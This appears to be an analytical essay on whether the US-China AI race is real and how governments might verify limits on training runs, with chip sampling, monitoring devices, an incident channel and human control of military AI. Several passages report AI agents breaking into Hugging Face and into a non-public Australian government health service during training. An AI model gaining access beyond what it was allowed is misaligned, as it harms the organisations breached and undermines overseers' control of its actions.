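*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how American technology companies have used the idea of a race with China to ask for policies they want. Liu drew on the paper for her article in Transformer. The article compares companies' and investors' statements in advertisements, policy papers and hearings with the contracts, laws and investments they stood to gain from.

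Some of the gains are large. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Palantir, whose chief executive says that either "we own AI" or China and Russia will, has won military contracts worth up to $10 billion. After writing an essay on beating China, Leopold Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that buys into energy, chips and data centres and reportedly grew to more than $1.5 billion.

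Other companies wanted fewer rules. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill in 2024, but he mainly objected that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. The campaign may have helped defeat the bill, but the veto doesn't show that the argument about China persuaded the governor.

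In general, this method can show who repeated a claim and what they gained, but not whether a policy would have been different without them. It is also easier to find companies that profit from fear of China than to check whether companies that would profit from less fear say the opposite. Nvidia, for example, would earn more if Washington stopped worrying about Chinese AI, and it has called export controls "misguided". Transformer also has an interest, which it discloses, because its main funder supported research centres that shaped Biden's chip policy.

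Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, goes further and calls the story of a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". His claim fits the public evidence fairly well, although some Chinese executives also talk about superintelligence.

Lovely looked for the evidence behind one influential claim. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI. The same day, one of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely searched the commission's 793-page report. It mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in the sections that recommended an American race, and offered no evidence that China was in one. Reuters printed Helberg's claim unchallenged, in a story that far more people would read than the report.

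Lovely also found basic mistakes, such as references to a product called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed. These mistakes suggest carelessness but aren't direct evidence about China's intentions. Lovely says China might be racing anyway. The search shows only that the commission asked Congress for an enormous project without publishing evidence for its main premise.

### What defenders of the story can say

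A claim can be true even if the person making it profits from it. A company that sells measles vaccine profits from warnings about measles, and measles is still dangerous. The profits are a reason to check the claim carefully, as Lovely did, but they can't settle whether China is racing.

The rivalry is also older than the talk about AI. The United States and China were already arguing over Taiwan, trade and the South China Sea, and both would want better military technology even if nobody had ever mentioned AGI. Chinese leaders would probably have seen American chip controls as hostile whatever reasons the United States gave. Talk of a race may therefore affect what the two countries compete for, and how urgently, more than whether they compete.

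Export controls could be worth having even if they provoke China. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without controls there is a 20% chance that China sprints for AGI, and a 50% chance that such a sprint succeeds before America does. The chance of a Chinese victory is then 10%. If controls raise the chance of a sprint to 30% but halve its chance of success to 25%, the chance of a Chinese victory falls to 7.5%. So two people can agree that controls provoke China and still disagree about whether to have them. Someone who mainly fears losing will prefer the controls, while someone who mainly fears an accident in a race may not, because the controls make a race more likely.

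Controls might also allow more time for safety work by lengthening America's lead over China. But they do nothing to ease the competition among American companies, which may not use the extra time for it.

Even if everyone stopped talking about a race, an American success could start one. The writer Gwern made this point in a reply to Lovely, drawing on the physicist Steve Hsu's account of his meetings in China. Hsu found no Chinese Manhattan Project, but he did find quiet confidence that China could let the Americans go first and catch up a few years later. Gwern argued that if the United States then built AGI, Xi would realise his mistake and start a crash programme, and China would catch up in perhaps a year. Gwern thought that people who wanted to race had no good answer to the question of what America would do with that year.

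## Could the two governments stop racing without losing?

The United States and China could probably agree to limit the largest AI training runs, because those runs need data centres that are hard to hide. But the tools for checking what happens inside the data centres are mostly untested, and neither government has offered to slow down. In 2026 they agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other about serious accidents. This could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but neither country will be able to use it to check whether the other is racing.

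### What each country could see

In an assurance game, a country can safely hold back only if it has good evidence that its rival is holding back too. In *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield advises governments to check whether a rival is sprinting before they start sprinting themselves. He suggests tracking the rival's researchers, computing power and government spending, and spying on its officials and scientists.

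| What a country could watch | What it might reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Large data centres** | The size of the rival's effort | What the chips are doing |
| **Chip sales and chip factories** | Roughly how many chips the rival has | Smuggled chips, and chips rented abroad |
| **Researchers who stop publishing** | A secret project | Projects staffed by unknown people |
| **State budgets** | A national programme | Private or disguised spending |

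Each of these clues could have an innocent explanation. Researchers, for example, also stop publishing when they join a company that wants to protect its products. Several clues together would therefore be much better evidence than any one alone.

Algorithms are far harder to watch. A better training method might fit in a short document, and no satellite can photograph it.

The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem with missiles. In 1972 they agreed to freeze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, and each checked the other with its own satellites. Launchers were sensible to limit because satellites could count them. But the agreement didn't limit how many warheads a missile could carry, so both countries put several on each missile and their arsenals kept growing.

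Limits on AI data centres could fail in the same way. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, after two years a developer could use the permitted computing power to train a model that would originally have needed nine times as much. The governments would have to keep lowering the limit and agree on how fast to do it.

### How inspectors might check a training run

Satellites can find a data centre, but somebody has to check what its chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which is named after a language model built by Google's DeepMind:

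1. Each advanced chip occasionally saves a record of the model it is working on.
2. The developer keeps detailed records of how it trained each model.
3. Inspectors examine a sample of chips and check that the developer's records account for what they find.
4. Governments keep track of chips after they leave the factory, so that nobody can build up a hidden stock.

The inspectors could check a small random sample of chips. Suppose a country has a million advanced chips and uses 1% of them for a forbidden training run. If inspectors pick 300 chips at random, the chance that they miss every chip involved is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%, so they would catch the run about 95% of the time. This works only if they know where all million chips are.

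Tracking chips is easiest while a few foreign factories make nearly all the advanced ones. China is now trying to make its own, partly because of American export controls, so inspectors would eventually need access to Chinese factories too. Bessent thinks China is probably "many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right, there is still time to set up a tracking system, but doing so will get harder the longer the two countries wait.

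*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check on large AI projects. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. A government that cheated would have to get past all six. If each caught only half of all violations, and they were fully independent, together they would miss only one in 64.

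They would probably be less independent than that in practice. A government determined to cheat could both tamper with the devices and threaten the whistleblowers, and a Chinese engineer who reported a secret state project to foreigners would be taking a terrible risk. Baker and colleagues say that some of the technology hasn't been built or properly tested. A government that believed a few months' lead could decide the balance of power would be foolish to rely on it today.

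Inspections could also leak secrets. OpenAI wouldn't want Chinese inspectors to learn how it trains its models, and a Chinese company would feel the same about American inspectors. The best device would therefore reveal only one fact, such as whether a training run had exceeded the agreed limit.

### When information helps and when it hurts

If a country is racing only because it wrongly believes its rival is, better information can lead it to stop. But in some of the formal models, a country becomes more reckless when it learns that a rival is close behind. Which effect is larger depends mainly on how likely the rival is to be racing.

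Suppose the United States is racing because it isn't sure what China is doing, and that the risk of disaster is 20% if it keeps racing and 5% if it stops. If a reliable inspection showed that China wasn't racing, the United States would stop. If the inspection showed that China was racing, the United States would also learn how close China was and cut corners, which would add some further risk.

If there is a 40% chance that China is racing, the inspection has a 60% chance of reducing the risk by 15 percentage points, an average reduction of nine points. Seeing a close rival would have to add more than 22 points to the risk to cancel this out. If there is a 90% chance that China is racing, the average reduction is only 1.5 points, and an increase of less than two points would cancel it out.

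Checking whether a rival is racing is most useful when there is a good chance that it isn't, which seems to be the case for China and AGI on the public evidence. Checking can do more harm than good when the rival is almost certainly racing and only its strength is unknown. Washington already knows that Chinese models are only months behind, which is much of the alarming news that checking could reveal.

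But this example assumes that the United States would stop if it learned that China wasn't racing. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would have no reason to stop. The American companies would also still be racing each other, so the risk might fall much less than 15 points.

### From Beijing to Washington

Diplomacy in 2026 has hardly touched on any of this. Trump visited Beijing in May, and Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on AI safety. He said they could talk because "we are in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026).

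Asia Times (2026) describes a very different view in China. When news came in July that the United States wanted to discuss AI in September, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington was asking because it feared Beijing was getting ahead. They also expected the United States to tighten its controls on Chinese AI, and thought this would only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient.

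Both sides therefore took the same talks as a sign of their own strength. A proposal for restraint can be misread even more badly. A commenter on Belfield's essay says Japan supposedly began its biological weapons programme because Westerners were writing about banning such weapons and the Japanese assumed the West already had them. American calls for limits on superintelligence could similarly persuade someone in Beijing that the United States is close to building it.

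When Xi came to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes these terms, citing a White House fact sheet.

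China's Foreign Ministry gave a similar account but called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The difference in names is harmless, but the two governments have described a meeting differently before. Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations compares their accounts of the May summit in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026) and finds that both claimed to have agreed on stability but meant different things by it.

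Neither agreement limits what anyone can build. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

### What happened in November

Bessent set out the American agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping AI under human control, and to create a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. He added that "we should harbor no illusions" about the two countries' differences, according to a Reuters report carried in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

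Testing models before release is the most promising item, because the two countries could compare methods without revealing their best models. But EconoTimes reports that China's public summary of the planned talks didn't list such testing. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reports that Bessent didn't say whether the incident channel was working yet.

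Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump told NBC they had agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" of minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

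The phrase "minimum guardrails" seems to come from that interview, not an official text. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account includes both leaders' calls for cooperation but no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

It is also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Two days before the leaders met, the governments hadn't announced a separate date for it. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the next round. But an hour-long meeting that also covered trade, farming and Iran can't have covered how to test an AI model in much detail.

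At the summit Trump rejected "globalist regulation", but afterwards he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). He could consistently oppose rules made by an international body and accept a few agreed with Xi. But he said he wouldn't accept regulation that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", and investors might well think a limit on the largest training runs would do that. The next day he repeated that "whoever wins SI wins".

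### What an incident channel could do

The incident channel would be most useful if an AI attacked something in the other country by accident. OpenAI's agents have already broken into Hugging Face, and OpenAI says one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during a training exercise in June. If the service had been Chinese, officials in Beijing might have suspected the American government, and a quick message could have explained what had happened.

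Experts who spoke to VOA disagreed slightly about what the two countries should report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country would be likely to trigger a report. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would give more warning, but could produce so many reports that officials stopped paying attention.

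Triolo also pointed out that governments can only report what they know, so both would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. Those reports could still come late. The Hugging Face attack ended on 13 July, but OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Even with a hotline to Beijing, the American government might have had nothing useful to report during that week.

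The channel could even cause trouble if the countries haven't agreed on what a warning means. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article described by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that they still lack shared criteria for when to give notice and how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. A country that had launched a real attack could also use the channel to claim it was an accident.

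The channel is still worth having because it requires little of the two countries and both gain from it even if they keep racing. Triolo thinks it could work during periods of tension if the two governments protect the sensitive information they share. It would also give officials some practice at exchanging technical facts, which they would need for any later agreement on inspections.

### Human control of military AI

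On 20 November Bessent announced a more specific agreement from Shenzhen, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep people involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and not to let AI act on its own in "major military actions". But no written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side had explained how the agreement would work by 28 November.

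The wording is vague. "Any military decisions" could include a drone choosing where to fly, while "major military actions" might cover only large attacks. Human involvement could mean a general studying the evidence and deciding, or an officer having ten seconds to approve a computer's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war.

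Even a clear rule would be hard to check. A drone that needs a person's approval to fire can look exactly like one that doesn't, because the difference is in the software. In September the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. If the command followed Bessent's rule, Chinese officials would have no easy way to confirm it.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put the agreement in writing. It may hold without inspections because breaking it would gain little, and neither president has much reason to let a computer start a war without his approval. A broader promise not to build AGI would be harder to keep without inspections if the first country to break it expected to dominate the other.

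Bessent said human control of military operations had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview he said the United States "must stay ahead". The agreement could make accidental war less likely, but it doesn't slow the development of more capable AI.

### Slowing down while staying ahead

People inside AI companies have proposed going further. In July 2026 employees published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", calling for slower AI development. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

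Amodei also wants the United States to keep its lead over China. Whether he can have both depends on who slows down. Suppose the United States is four months ahead. If both countries halve their speed, the United States keeps its lead, and China needs eight months instead of four to reach today's American level. If only the United States halves its speed, China catches up in eight months.

This second calculation is probably too pessimistic. Chinese companies move quickly partly because they can learn from American ones, so they would have less to copy if the Americans slowed down. Nobody knows how large this effect is. It would disappear if China caught up, and a Chinese company that wanted to lead might then make advances of its own.

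Amodei's first step is easy to reconcile with keeping the lead. An outside evaluator working inside a company might delay some models by a few weeks, but could make the other two steps easier. OpenAI would find it easier to slow down if an evaluator it trusted could confirm that Anthropic was slowing down too. The evaluator could also tell the American government about accidents, which the government would need to know about for the incident channel to work.

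The second step would use up part of the lead unless China slowed down as well. That could be a good use of the lead, as Aschenbrenner argued, but four months is too short to cover a year's delay. Companies that agreed to slow down together might also break American competition law, so they would probably need the government's help.

The two aims conflict at the third step. Global cooperation could preserve the American lead only if China agreed to stay behind. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of restraint, the leader has to let its rival catch up before both move forward together, but Amodei is asking for the opposite. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why China should accept permanent second place in a technology that Americans say will decide the balance of power.

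China might accept being four months behind if it cares mostly about using AI in its economy, as its plans suggest, because the delay would do it little harm. But Americans would then also have less reason to insist on staying ahead. Their lead would mainly protect them in case Beijing changed its mind, which is a reasonable thing to want but a weaker reason to keep racing.

The United States could also sell China more advanced chips on condition that they came with monitoring devices, and accept similar devices in its own data centres. China would get more computing power, and both countries would get better evidence. America's lead in computing power would shrink, so Washington would have to decide how much of it to give up for that evidence.

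#### The critics

Many American critics think any slowdown would be a mistake. In The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026), Bessent calls the American labs "our shield against SI" because he thinks they provide the best defence against cyberattacks that use Chinese models. This is a serious argument, since defenders need good AI to find weaknesses before attackers do. But it is an argument for staying ahead of the attackers, which would still be possible if both countries slowed down.

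Bessent weakened his case by saying that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both admitted that their own models broke into other organisations' computers in 2026. American models are meant to protect Americans but sometimes attack them, which is a good reason for more testing.

Others doubt that China would agree to anything more ambitious. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the results of the September summit may be close to the most that US–China relations allow, according to VOA. China hopes to catch up, so it has little reason to accept a limit now. He still thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks.

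Some Americans want to go much further than Amodei. In November, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, who had earlier urged Trump to win the AI war. In the essay, Wang found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. A ban in the United States alone would remove the danger from American companies, but it would give China time to catch up and leave the world depending on China's restraint.

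A joint trial of the inspection methods would be a safer place to start. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists visited each other's nuclear test sites and measured an explosion at each, to see whether their methods could check a limit on underground tests. The treaty that set the limit was signed in 1974 but did not come into force until 1990, partly because Americans doubted they could verify it. The United States and China could test monitoring devices on a small data centre in each country, with nothing secret on the chips. Neither would have to slow down or reveal its progress, and both would learn whether a promise to slow down could be checked.
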